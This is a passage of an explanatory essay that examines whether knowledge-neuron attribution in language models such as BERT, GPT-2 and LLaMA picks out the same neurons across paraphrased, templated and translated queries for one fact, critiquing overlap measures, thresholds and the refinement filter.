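# Do knowledge neurons stay the same when a fact is paraphrased, put in another template or translated?

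## Knowledge neurons and how they are attributed to a fact

A researcher can ask a language model for the capital of Ireland by having it complete "The capital of Ireland is ___", "Ireland has its capital in ___", or the French "La capitale de l'Irlande est ___". These queries all ask for the same fact, which the research literature writes as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Ireland, capital, Dublin). Since 2021, researchers have had methods for tracing such an answer to a few units inside the model, which they call the fact's knowledge neurons. These methods should pick out the same neurons for every version of the query if the neurons store the fact, but there is no strong reason to expect this if they only store something about how one particular sentence leads to the word "Dublin". This matters in practice because anyone who corrects or deletes a fact by changing its neurons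 needs the change to work for every wording.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

The neurons in question sit in one part of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which then processes each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out some constant terms, they write the layer as

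$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x}K^{\top})\,V$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that represents the text at one position, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of $K$ is called a "key", and the corresponding row of $V$ is its "value". Multiplying $\mathbf{x}$ by the keys gives one number per key, which is high when the input matches that key well. Each number is then used as the weight on the key's value, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the values. The layer works like a lookup in which many entries can match at once, to different degrees.

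A neuron is one of those intermediate numbers, together with its key and its value. The number itself is the neuron's activation. BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, has 12 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. The $i$-th neuron of layer $l$ is usually written $w_i^{(l)}$.

Some evidence supports the word "memory". Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and retrieved the 25 passages that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the same word, while keys in the upper layers tended to respond to a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, the next word a value ranked highest matched the actual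 next word of its key's top passage at most about 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance but still low.

Other results in the same study make it less obvious that a fact should depend on only a handful of neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least about 68% of the examples, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. If lower-layer keys respond to surface wording, they respond to exactly what a paraphrase changes. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer as a module for retrieving knowledge, but only as "one interpretation", and that caution seems right.

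### Testing whether a model knows a fact

Before looking for a fact's neurons, researchers need to test whether the model knows the fact. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard test, along with a collection of facts called LAMA, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They say a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing object in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one template by hand for each relation, with slots for subject and object, and used it for every fact of that relation.

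Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that for some relations, other templates give better or worse results, and concluded that the test gives a lower bound on a model's knowledge. This is a reasonable interpretation of a failed query, but it assumes that the fact is in the model regardless of the wording, and that some sentences retrieve it while others don't. The search for knowledge neurons relies on the same assumption.

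### Scoring each neuron

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues adopted the fill-in-the-blank test to ask which neurons contribute to the correct answer. They used BERT-base, which receives the sentence with a mask in place of the missing word, and examined only the neurons at the masked position. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2021 and at a computational linguistics conference in 2022.

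The method starts from one query $x$ and its correct answer $y^*$. It treats the probability of that answer as a function of a single neuron's activation:

$$P_x(\hat{w}_i^{(l)}) = p\big(y^* \mid x,\; w_i^{(l)} = \hat{w}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The symbol $\hat{w}_i^{(l)}$ is the value the experimenter assigns to the neuron. If this is the value the model computes itself, written $\overline{w}_i^{(l)}$, then $P_x$ is the model's ordinary probability for "Dublin". If it is zero, $P_x$ is the probability for "Dublin" with the neuron switched off.

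Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) propose in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, can measure how much a neuron contributes to the probability. The method adds up the gradients, meaning how fast the probability changes as the activation changes, from a baseline to the activation's actual value. The paper shows that the gradient at the actual value alone can mislead. For example, suppose a function climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit, even though it is responsible for the entire rise.

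Dai and colleagues applied this to neurons, with zero as the baseline:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \overline{w}_i^{(l)} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\,\overline{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, so $\alpha\,\overline{w}_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at some fraction of its real strength. The term inside the integral is the gradient of the answer's probability at that point. Multiplying by $\overline{w}_i^{(l)}$ accounts for the distance that the activation travels. A computer cannot evaluate the integral directly, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a sum over 20 evenly spaced steps. If $g_k$ is the gradient when the activation stands at $k/20$ of its actual value, the sum gives

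$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) \approx \overline{w}_i^{(l)} \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_{20}}{20}$$

A neuron's attribution score is its actual activation multiplied by the average of twenty gradients, taken with the activation set to 5% of its actual value, then 10%, and so on up to 100%.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline. Only one neuron changes in the formula above, so its score is $P_x(\overline{w}_i^{(l)}) - P_x(0)$, apart from the error of the 20-step sum. If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, and 0.10 when one neuron is set to zero, that neuron's score is 0.50, regardless of how the probability changes in between. The score measures how much the answer's probability falls when this neuron alone is set to zero, so a neuron can score low simply because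 others compensate for its absence.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that the proofs singling out integrated gradients assume that the path from baseline to input is fixed in advance. This is mostly not a concern for a single neuron, because there is only one direct route from zero to its actual activation. The baseline still has to be chosen, and *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) uses one other than zero. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) locates neurons with that later variant and still applies a threshold to the scores for one query.

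### From scores to a set of neurons

After computing an attribution score for every neuron in the model for a given query, Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score for that query. They called these neurons the coarse set.

Suppose the four highest scores for "The capital of Ireland is ___" are 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08. The threshold is 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10, so the coarse set contains only the first three neurons.

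Because the threshold depends on the highest score, whether one neuron is included can depend on another neuron's score. Suppose a second wording raises the top score to 0.70 and leaves the other three unchanged. The threshold becomes 0.14, so the neuron with 0.12 drops out and the set shrinks to two, although that neuron contributes as much as before. Some disagreement between sets could therefore come from the threshold and not from a change in the neurons that drop out.

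Dai and colleagues called the set coarse because they expected it to include neurons that deal with syntax or vocabulary, so they kept only the neurons shared by many queries for the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact in BERT-base. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Suppressing neurons chosen only by how active they were lowered the probability by just 1.5%, so the attribution scores do find neurons with some influence on the answer.

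A neuron can influence a prediction without storing the fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applies the same scores and 20% threshold to grammatical phenomena, where there is no fact to store, and the procedure can still select neurons. It therefore seems safest to use "knowledge neuron" for any neuron that an attribution method selects for a fact, without assuming what the neuron does.

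### One query, one answer

The calculation takes one query and one answer and returns a set of neurons for that pair, not for the fact itself. A new wording changes the vector that reaches each feed-forward layer at the masked position. That can change the activations, the gradients and the highest score, and therefore which neurons are in the set. The sets may still be the same for every wording, but that would be a finding about the model, since the method does not guarantee it.

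Translation changes the answer as well as the query, and sometimes it changes the number of tokens in the answer. "Hamburg" is one token in multilingual BERT's vocabulary, while the French "Hambourg" splits into two. The probability that the method differentiates is then not the same quantity in the two languages.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, describe the localization assumption as the view that a model stores a fact in a few knowledge neurons. They reason that, if this is true, rephrased queries for one fact should lead to the same neurons, with any differences mainly due to errors of the method. Dai and colleagues had based their filter on a similar hypothesis, that different queries for a fact share the neurons that really express it. Chen and colleagues reject the assumption as a general rule and propose that the neurons are associated with the query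 rather than with the fact.

The proviso about errors makes the assumption harder to test than it looks, because any single mismatch could be explained by noise in the scores or by the cut-off. A mismatch would count against the assumption if it were large, appeared for many facts and persisted under a different attribution method, but checking for this takes many queries per fact.

### ParaRel and mLAMA

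For English, most of the studies use ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations, with between 2 and 20 templates per relation and 8.63 on average. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built it for *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) to check whether models give the same answer to paraphrased queries. They started from the LAMA templates, added paraphrases from an existing automatic collection and from Wikipedia sentences, and wrote some themselves. Two other experts then corrected the list. When graduate students checked a sample of the templates, their judgements matched the intended label for 95.5% of the paraphrases.

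Dai and colleagues kept the 34 relations with at least four templates, which gave them 253,448 queries for 27,738 facts. Chen and colleagues kept 36 relations and ran the queries on GPT-2, LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. A single search for the neurons took them about 20 seconds on GPT-2 and five minutes on either LLaMA model, which may be one reason so little of this work uses larger models.

Elazar and colleagues note that not all the paraphrases are strictly equivalent. One relation has the templates "[X] is a member of [Y]" and "[X] is affiliated with [Y]", but it is possible to be affiliated with an organisation without being a member. A difference in neurons between two such templates might reflect a small difference in meaning.

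The model's answers also vary between paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-base gave the same answer to only 58.5% of paraphrase pairs, even when it had to choose from a list of suitable objects. It named the correct object 45.8% of the time with the original LAMA templates, but did so with every template for only 27.0% of facts. The attribution method always scores neurons for the correct answer, so unless a study first removes the queries that the model gets wrong, some of its neuron sets are for answers the model would not have given.

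The main resource for other languages is mLAMA. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) built it by machine-translating the LAMA templates and taking the names of people and places from public databases (*Multilingual LAMA*). The English part has 37,498 facts, and *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) counts 43 relations in it. The full dataset covers 53 languages, but on average a language has only 43% of the facts, so a comparison across many languages is limited to the facts they share.

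Multilingual BERT's answers also change with the language of the query. When Kassner and colleagues asked it which country things were created in, its most frequent answer was Japan in English, Italy in Italian and Germany in German, for the same set of facts. In 32 of the 53 languages, its accuracy was below 60% of its English accuracy on the same facts.

mLAMA has a single template per relation in each language, and this limits what it can show about neurons. The template is not always grammatical, since French, for instance, needs a different preposition for Cyprus, Mexico and India. More importantly, an English query and its Italian translation differ in wording as well as in language. If their neuron sets differ, mLAMA alone cannot tell us whether the language made the difference or whether a second English wording would have changed the set just as much.

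## Measuring whether two neuron sets agree

To find out whether different wordings lead to the same neurons, a researcher has to turn several sets into one number, and the result depends heavily on the formula. Take three queries for the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and suppose that each has a coarse set of four neurons, with a letter for each neuron:

- "The capital of Ireland is ___" gives {a, b, c, d}.
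- "Ireland has its capital in ___" gives {a, b, e, f}.
- "Ireland's capital city is ___" gives {a, g, h, i}.

### Four measures on one example

The simplest measure is the raw count of shared neurons. The first two queries share a and b, while the third shares only a with each of them, so a pair shares 1.33 neurons on average. This count means little without the sizes of the sets, since two shared neurons are half of a set of four but a twentieth of a set of forty.

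Jaccard overlap corrects for size by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number of neurons in either set:

$$J(N_1, N_2) = \frac{|N_1 \cap N_2|}{|N_1 \cup N_2|}$$

The first two queries share two neurons out of six, which gives 0.33. Each of the other two pairs shares one out of seven, or 0.14. The mean over the three pairs is 0.21.

For more than two queries, it is also possible to compare all the sets at once. Chen and colleagues begin with a strict version, which divides the number of neurons that appear in every set by the number that appear in any set:

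$$\mathrm{CS}_{\text{strict}} = \frac{|N_1 \cap N_2 \cap \dots \cap N_k|}{|N_1 \cup N_2 \cup \dots \cup N_k|}$$

Only neuron a appears in all three sets, and the sets contain nine distinct neurons altogether, so the strict score is 1/9, or about 0.11. For two queries, the formula is Jaccard overlap.

They then relax the numerator to include any neuron that appears in more than one set, and this relaxed version is the consistency score they use:

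$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{|\{n : n \text{ is in at least two of } N_1, \dots, N_k\}|}{|N_1 \cup N_2 \cup \dots \cup N_k|}$$

Now b counts as well as a, and the score is 2/9, or 0.22. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Attribution makes mistakes, and under the strict formula a neuron does not count as shared if the method misses it even once. The relaxed score is also never lower than the strict one for the same sets, so a low value is stronger evidence against the localization assumption.

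| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean raw count | (2 + 1 + 1) / 3 | 1.33 neurons |
| Mean pairwise Jaccard | (2/6 + 1/7 + 1/7) / 3 | 0.21 |
| Strict intersection over union | 1/9 | 0.11 |
| Relaxed consistency score | 2/9 | 0.22 |

### What extra paraphrases do

If a fourth, awkward wording gives four new neurons, {j, k, l, m}, the strict score drops to zero because no neuron appears in all four sets. The relaxed score falls to 2/13, or 0.15, and mean Jaccard halves to 0.10 because three of the six pairs share no neurons.

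Adding queries can never raise the strict score, because each new neuron set can only remove neurons from the numerator and add neurons to the denominator. A fact with twenty paraphrases will therefore tend to look less consistent than a fact with four, even if the model treats them alike. This is a problem with ParaRel, whose relations differ widely in their number of templates.

The relaxed score can rise or fall depending on how the sets differ, as two invented patterns show. In both, every query selects four neurons.

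- **Core:** every query selects the same two neurons, plus two that no other query selects.
- **Pool:** the fact has a pool of sixteen neurons, and every query selects four of them at random.

| Number of queries | Core: strict and relaxed | Core: mean Jaccard | Pool: strict | Pool: relaxed | Pool: mean Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
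| 9 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

(The pool figures are averages over many random draws.)

In the core pattern, the same two neurons turn up for every query, which is roughly what the localization assumption predicts if the attribution method adds some noise. Yet with nine queries its relaxed score is only 0.10. In the pool pattern, no neuron turns up reliably, and editing the neurons found for one query would miss most of those found for the next, but the relaxed score is 0.76. With nine queries, the consistency score therefore ranks these two facts in the wrong order for testing whether a fact has a small, fixed set of neurons.

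Real facts may fit neither pattern. Still, I would give little weight to a difference in consistency score between two relations unless they have similar numbers of templates.

Adding wordings that resemble the existing ones makes the mean Jaccard estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. But mean Jaccard only compares pairs of neuron sets, so it can't distinguish one neuron that recurs in every set from several neurons that each recur in a few. A count of how many queries select each neuron would show the difference and take up little space in a paper.

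For these reasons, it is unsafe to compare figures from different papers. The three Irish sets yield 0.11, 0.21 or 0.22 depending on the formula, and converting one figure into another requires the sets themselves. The figure also depends on the number of queries, the size of the sets and the stage at which the researcher compares them. Refining removes the neurons that too few queries share, so refined sets from two halves of a fact's queries should agree more than the coarse sets they came from.

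### Threshold effects

Because the cut-off is 0.2 times the top score, a change in the top score alone can change which neurons are in the set. In the earlier example, only the top score rose, from 0.50 to 0.70, and the set shrank from three neurons to two, giving a Jaccard overlap of 0.67.

The effect is larger when many neurons score close to the cut-off. Suppose a query has one neuron at 0.50 and ten at 0.12. All eleven pass the cut-off of 0.10. If rewording the query raises only the top score, to 0.70, the cut-off becomes 0.14, only the top neuron passes, and overlap falls to 1/11, or 0.09. A reader who saw only this overlap would conclude that the rewording had replaced nearly all of the fact's neurons.

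A fixed cut-off doesn't solve this, because an attribution score is a fall in the answer's probability and so can't exceed that probability. If one wording gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.08, no neuron can reach a cut-off of 0.10 for that wording.

Another option is to keep the same number of top-scoring neurons for every query. This removes differences in set size, which lower the Jaccard overlap even when one set contains the other. For example, a set of two neurons inside a set of eight has an overlap of only 0.25. But a fixed number also adds weak neurons to the set when a query has only one or two strong ones. The best check is probably to recompute the overlap at several cut-offs and see whether the conclusion holds.

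Research on consistency uses another cut-off to separate "consistent" from "inconsistent" facts. Chen and colleagues use both a fixed consistency score of 0.1 and a value from Otsu's method, which splits numbers into two groups that differ as much as possible. Otsu's method gives about 0.15 for GPT-2, 0.17 for LLaMA 2 7B and 0.08 for LLaMA 3 8B. By these cut-offs, a fact that scores 0.12 is consistent in LLaMA 3 but inconsistent in the other two models. The method also splits a smooth spread of scores in two, even if there are not two kinds of fact.

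To check how much the choice matters, Chen and colleagues varied the consistency cut-off from 0.04 to 0.80 in steps of 0.02. The proportion of inconsistent facts changed, but they found some at every value. This supports the claim that such facts exist but does little to establish how common they are. The test also did not change the neuron sets, so it cannot show how much the attribution cut-off contributes to the low scores.

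Their significance test is even less informative. They report that the two groups of facts differ in consistency (p < 10⁻⁶), but they formed the groups by splitting the facts by consistency score, so the averages were bound to differ.

### Comparing scores instead of sets

A researcher can avoid the attribution cut-off by comparing the scores directly, most obviously with rank correlation. Spearman's version ranks all the neurons by score for each query and measures how closely the two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the example with scores of 0.50 and 0.70, no neuron changes rank, so the correlation is exactly 1.

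Unfortunately, this works badly when a model has tens of thousands of neurons and only a few matter. If $d_i$ is the difference between a neuron's two ranks and $n$ is the number of neurons, the formula (without ties) is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ over all neurons can be almost perfect even when the two top-four sets have no neurons in common. If a rewording swapped the top four of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons with the bottom four and left the rest of the ranking unchanged, $\rho$ would still be 0.9987.

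The correlation can also be close to zero even if the top four neurons keep their ranks, when the other 36,860 are in random order. Most of those 36,860 have little effect on the answer, so their order may be mostly noise.

Limiting the calculation to high-scoring neurons helps, but it brings back a cut-off. A better compromise may be to compute the overlap of the top 1, 2, 5, 20 and so on, and to show the whole curve. It also seems worth reporting how much a neuron from one query's set scores under another wording. A neuron that scores 0.12 under both wordings but misses the cut-off under the second is very different from one that drops from 0.12 to zero, yet both reduce set overlap equally.

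### What chance would produce

An overlap of 0.14 sounds tiny, but random sets would do far worse. If two queries select $m_1$ and $m_2$ neurons at random from $N$, the expected number in common is

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{N}$$

Two random sets of four neurons in BERT-base would share an average of 16/36,864, or about 0.0004, neurons, so only about one pair of sets in 2,300 would share any. If two wordings share one neuron out of four, their overlap is therefore more than two thousand times what would be expected by chance.

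The two sets also fit the localization assumption poorly. Three of the four neurons changed with the wording, so suppressing the first query's neurons to erase the fact leaves three quarters of the second query's set untouched. Overlap above chance shows that the two sets are related, but the localization assumption requires them to be nearly the same.

The overlap expected by chance rises quickly with the size of the sets. Two random sets of 100 neurons in BERT-base would share 0.27 neurons on average. For nine queries, the relaxed consistency score expected by chance is about 0.0004 with four neurons per query and 0.011 with a hundred. The same levels apply to the GPT-2 in Chen and colleagues' heatmaps, which also has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. The facts they call inconsistent in that model have an average score of about 0.03, which would be some 70 times chance with four neurons per query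 but less than three times chance with a hundred. Any paper that reports a low overlap should therefore report how many neurons its sets contain.

Drawing at random from the whole model is also too easy a comparison. Dai and colleagues found most of the knowledge neurons in BERT-base in the topmost layers. If all of them came from just two layers, the pool would shrink to 6,144 neurons, and two random sets of four would share 0.0026 neurons on average. This is six times the overlap expected when drawing from the whole model, but still very small.

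### Overlap between different facts

A fairer baseline is the overlap between different facts. If two wordings of the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital share two neurons, and a query about a footballer's birthplace shares the same two, the overlap is not specific to that fact. Overlap between wordings of a fact is evidence that the neurons belong to it only if it exceeds the overlap between different facts.

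Dai and colleagues compared the refined neuron sets of different facts in BERT-base, first for pairs of facts with the same relation and then for pairs with different relations. As a baseline, they made the same comparisons using neurons chosen by activation alone.

| | Selected by attribution | Selected by activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
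| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Under attribution, facts with different relations share almost no neurons, while under the activation baseline they share nearly half. The approximate Jaccard overlaps, calculated from averages because the table does not list the individual sets, are 0.17 for the same relation and 0.01 for different relations under attribution, compared with 0.56 and 0.32 under the baseline. Researchers who looked only at how well neuron sets agree would prefer the baseline, even though suppressing its neurons has hardly any effect on the answer.

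Another experiment by Dai and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used Bing to collect texts that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, and texts that mention only the subject. The neurons they had selected by attribution had an average activation of 0.485 on texts with both, 0.019 on texts with only the subject, and −0.018 on random texts. For the neurons selected by activation, the averages were 2.472, 2.312 and 2.244. Those neurons are active whatever the text is about, so selecting by activation would pick them for every paraphrase of every fact.

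Two facts with the same relation share an average of 1.23 neurons, about 30% of each set, which is thousands of times above chance. Some of these neurons may respond to the relation or to sentence patterns that both facts use, rather than to one specific fact. Even facts with different relations share an average of 0.09 neurons, about 200 times what random sets would share.

Dai and colleagues' counts leave out the within-fact figure, and refined sets could not supply it fairly, because the refining step selects for exactly that agreement. A proper control would use coarse sets of similar size and compare several kinds of pair:

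- the same fact in two wordings, such as the first two Irish queries
- two facts in the same wording, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and "The capital of France is ___"
- two unrelated facts in different wordings
- two facts with the same answer, such as "The native language of Francis Ponge is ___" and "Karl Bodmer used to communicate in ___", which are both ParaRel queries with the answer "French"

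If the neuron sets for the Irish and French capital queries agree better than those for the two Irish ones, the neurons depend on the sentence or the relation more than on the fact. The queries with the answer "French" are included because a neuron might make that word more likely in any context. Such a neuron would get a high attribution score for both people without storing anything about either of them.

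### Neurons that matter for almost any input

Work on larger models shows that neuron sets can overlap even when the prompts have no fact in common. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call keystone neurons in open models of 0.5 to 47 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen models. They gave each model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. For each prompt they ranked the neurons by average activation, then kept those near the top for all four. They switched off more and more of these neurons, starting with the most active, until the model stopped working.

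Llama 3.1 8B has 30 keystone neurons out of 1,245,184. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, the sets for this model had a mean pairwise Jaccard overlap of 0.87. Across all the models, the mean overlap ranged from 0.74 to 0.97.

Part of this agreement comes from the method, which selects only neurons that are highly active on four very different prompts and so favours neurons that are insensitive to the input. The five groups also have the same structure, including a Chinese word problem in each. Still, two random sets of 30 would share only 0.0007 neurons on average, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. The agreement isn't about any particular fact, since the prompts include questions on Piaget, polynomials and prime numbers.

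Switching off the keystone neurons reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. One of them has four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing should get about a quarter right. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers, which is a much broader failure than forgetting facts.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activation changed. They then switched neurons off, starting from the top of the ranking, until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen tenfold. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B this took three neurons. Qin and colleagues state that the same three were identified for 16 texts in English, French, German, Chinese and Spanish, but their table lists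 only the number of neurons for each text, not which ones.

In their example, the model still gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 as the capital of France after they switched off one of the three neurons. The probability fell to 0.46 with two off and to 0.000005 with all three off. But with all three off, the model also answered "What is 2 + 2?" and a question about the language of Brazil with strings of backslashes. Someone who tested only the fact about Paris would have missed this, and might well decide that they had found where the model stores that fact.

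The results depend on thresholds here too, and on text length. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a tenfold rise in perplexity takes 45 neurons, but a search past 1,000 neurons did not produce a hundredfold rise. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the method consistently returned seven neurons for inputs of ten tokens or more, but between 10 and 39 for shorter inputs. Many fill-in-the-blank queries are shorter than ten tokens, so it would be worth testing whether attribution scores are also unstable on short queries. These results don't show that, because they come from a different method.

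"Neuron" also means different things in these papers. Ji and colleagues count every row or column of the weight matrices, including the attention modules. Most of the critical neurons in Qin and colleagues' study are in the last matrix of the feed-forward layer, after the intermediate units that Dai and colleagues scored. The proportions Qin and colleagues publish imply about 226 million neurons in Llama 3 8B, roughly 180 times Ji and colleagues' total for a model of the same size. We therefore can't tell from either set of results how many of a fact's knowledge neurons are critical for everything.

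The between-fact control would reveal any such neurons in the sets, because they would also appear for unrelated facts. In BERT-base, facts with different relations share 0.09 neurons on average, which suggests that few such neurons get into the refined sets. The coarse sets have not been through that filter and would need a separate count, as would larger models.

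## Relation templates and the filter that keeps shared neurons

A coarse set belongs to a single query. To find a fact's neurons, Dai and colleagues computed a coarse set for every template of the fact's relation and kept only the neurons that appeared in more than p% of these sets. These neurons form the fact's refined set.

The three Irish coarse sets from the previous section were {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, e, f} and {a, g, h, i}. At p = 70, a neuron has to appear in more than 2.1 of the three sets, meaning all three, so the filter keeps only a. At p = 65, two sets are enough, so the filter also keeps b.

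Dai and colleagues started p at 70% for each relation and adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until the relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. For a fact with nine queries, which is close to the average, a neuron has to appear in at least seven coarse sets to pass at 70%.

The procedure adjusts p until the average number of refined neurons falls between two and five, so the average of 4.13 doesn't show that BERT-base keeps a fact in about four neurons.

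### What the filter can remove

The filter relies on a fact's queries varying enough that they share the neurons that express the fact but not the "false positives" that deal with syntax or vocabulary.

But these queries have more in common than the fact. They all name Ireland, ask for a capital and have the answer "Dublin". A neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely in any context would pass the filter, and so would one that responds to any mention of Ireland. Even a neuron that responds to grammar could pass if the templates are alike. For example, two ParaRel templates for membership, "[X] is a member of [Y]" and "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]", both have "of" just before the gap.

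The filter can also remove useful neurons. Suppose a neuron helps the model recall the capital of Ireland, but only when the sentence starts with "Ireland". If four of the nine queries start that way, the neuron appears in at most four sets and misses the 70% threshold. Dai and colleagues would count it as a false positive, but someone who believes in query localization would say facts normally work this way.

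### Why a stable refined set proves little

Because the filter selects neurons for turning up under many wordings, a stable refined set is not evidence that facts have stable neurons.

Adjusting p makes this worse. In the earlier example of an invented fact with a pool of sixteen neurons, every query selects four at random. With nine queries, an average of 0.02 neurons pass at 70%, so the procedure lowers p. At 55%, an average of 0.78 pass, which is still too few. At 40%, a neuron only needs to appear in four of the nine sets, and an average of 2.65 do so by chance. This is within the target range, so the search stops and returns two or three knowledge neurons for the fact.

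The final value of p for each relation and the overlap between coarse sets before filtering would show whether real facts look like this, but Dai and colleagues' paper reports neither.

The closest substitute comes from *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, in which Niu, Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure on BERT-base, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B. They published the average number of neurons per fact that pass the filter when it is fixed at 70% of the wordings, before any adjustment. In BERT-base, the median relation has about 4.5 neurons per fact, but only 14 of the 34 relations fall between two and five. The median is about 10 in GPT-2 and 1.7 in LLaMA-2. In LLaMA-2, 12 of the 34 relations average fewer than one neuron per fact, so many of their facts have no neuron that recurs in 70% of the wordings.

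The relations in BERT-base ended at average thresholds between 52% and 96%, well above the 40% required for the random pool, which suggests that BERT-base does better than the pool. In LLaMA-2 the lowest relation ended at 36%, so a neuron could be absent for nearly two thirds of the queries and still count as one of the fact's knowledge neurons.

These counts don't show how much the coarse sets overlap, because they are reported without the sizes of those sets. Four recurring neurons would be 80% of a set of five but only 4% of a set of a hundred. The published table also seems to contain a mistake. The counts for BERT and GPT-2 are in the order they would have if sorted as text (1.512, 10.462, 14.862, and later 2.008), so they probably no longer match their relation labels. This would not affect the ranges and medians, which don't depend on the labels.

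### What the refined neurons do

The neurons the filter selects do affect the answer, even if the filter can't establish stability. Dai and colleagues found that suppressing these neurons lowered the correct answer's probability by 29% on average and amplifying them raised it by 31%. But amplifying neurons chosen by activation alone lowered it by 1.27%.

The direction of these effects is expected, since attribution favours neurons whose suppression lowers the answer's probability. Dai and colleagues don't describe holding out any wordings for the test, so it probably repeats the measurement used to select the neurons. The size of the effect is more interesting, because suppressing just four of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons lowers the answer's probability by a relative 29%. Still, a fall of that size would take "Dublin" from 0.60 to 0.43, which could easily leave it as the model's top answer.

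Rewriting the neurons had stronger effects. For ten facts per relation, Dai and colleagues took the refined neurons that fewer than 10% of the relation's other facts shared. From each neuron's value vector, they subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The model's answer changed for 48.5% of the facts, and the new answer became its top prediction for 34.4%. With the same number of random neurons, the figures were 4.7% and 0%. Random neurons are a weak control because most of them are probably inactive on the query, so changing their value vectors hardly affects the output. Neurons from the same layers with similar activations would have been a fairer comparison.

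Another experiment suggests that many refined neurons contribute to more than one fact. For each of four relations, Dai and colleagues found the 20 neurons that appeared most often in the refined sets for its facts and set their value vectors to zero. The model's perplexity on the relation rose by 107% for place of birth, 37% for citizenship, 128% for occupation and 141% for work location. Its perplexity on other relations rose by 1% to 10%. Twenty neurons are unlikely to store each person's birthplace separately, so they more likely contribute to the relation as a whole or to common answers.

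The web texts test the refined neurons on wordings that weren't used to select them. As the previous section described, these neurons were far more active on texts that mention both subject and object than on texts with only the subject. But Dai and colleagues masked the object in the first kind of text and a random word in the second. The neurons may therefore be responding to a masked word that should be "Dublin", or that could be any city, which the subject-only texts lack.

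Comparing only texts that contain both names avoids this problem, because the masked word is always the object. For the capital of Ireland, "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" gave a mean activation of 5.77. A sentence that calls Dublin perhaps "the most iconic destination in all of Ireland" gave only 1.27, although the subject and the answer are the same. This suggests that the neurons depend on the relation as well as on the answer word. However, Dai and colleagues show only the texts with the two highest and two lowest activations for three facts. Averages over all the texts, grouped by whether they express the relation, would be much more convincing.

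### The same procedure applied to grammar

If the procedure finds neurons that store facts, it should work less well on sentences that don't depend on a fact. Niu and colleagues tested this with determiner-noun agreement, the rule that makes "those horses" correct and "that horses" wrong. They took 1,000 sentence pairs from BLiMP, where the sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, and extracted 283 combinations of a determiner and a noun. They then put each combination into all 1,000 sentences, masked the determiner and ran the usual search, as if the sentences were paraphrases of one fact.

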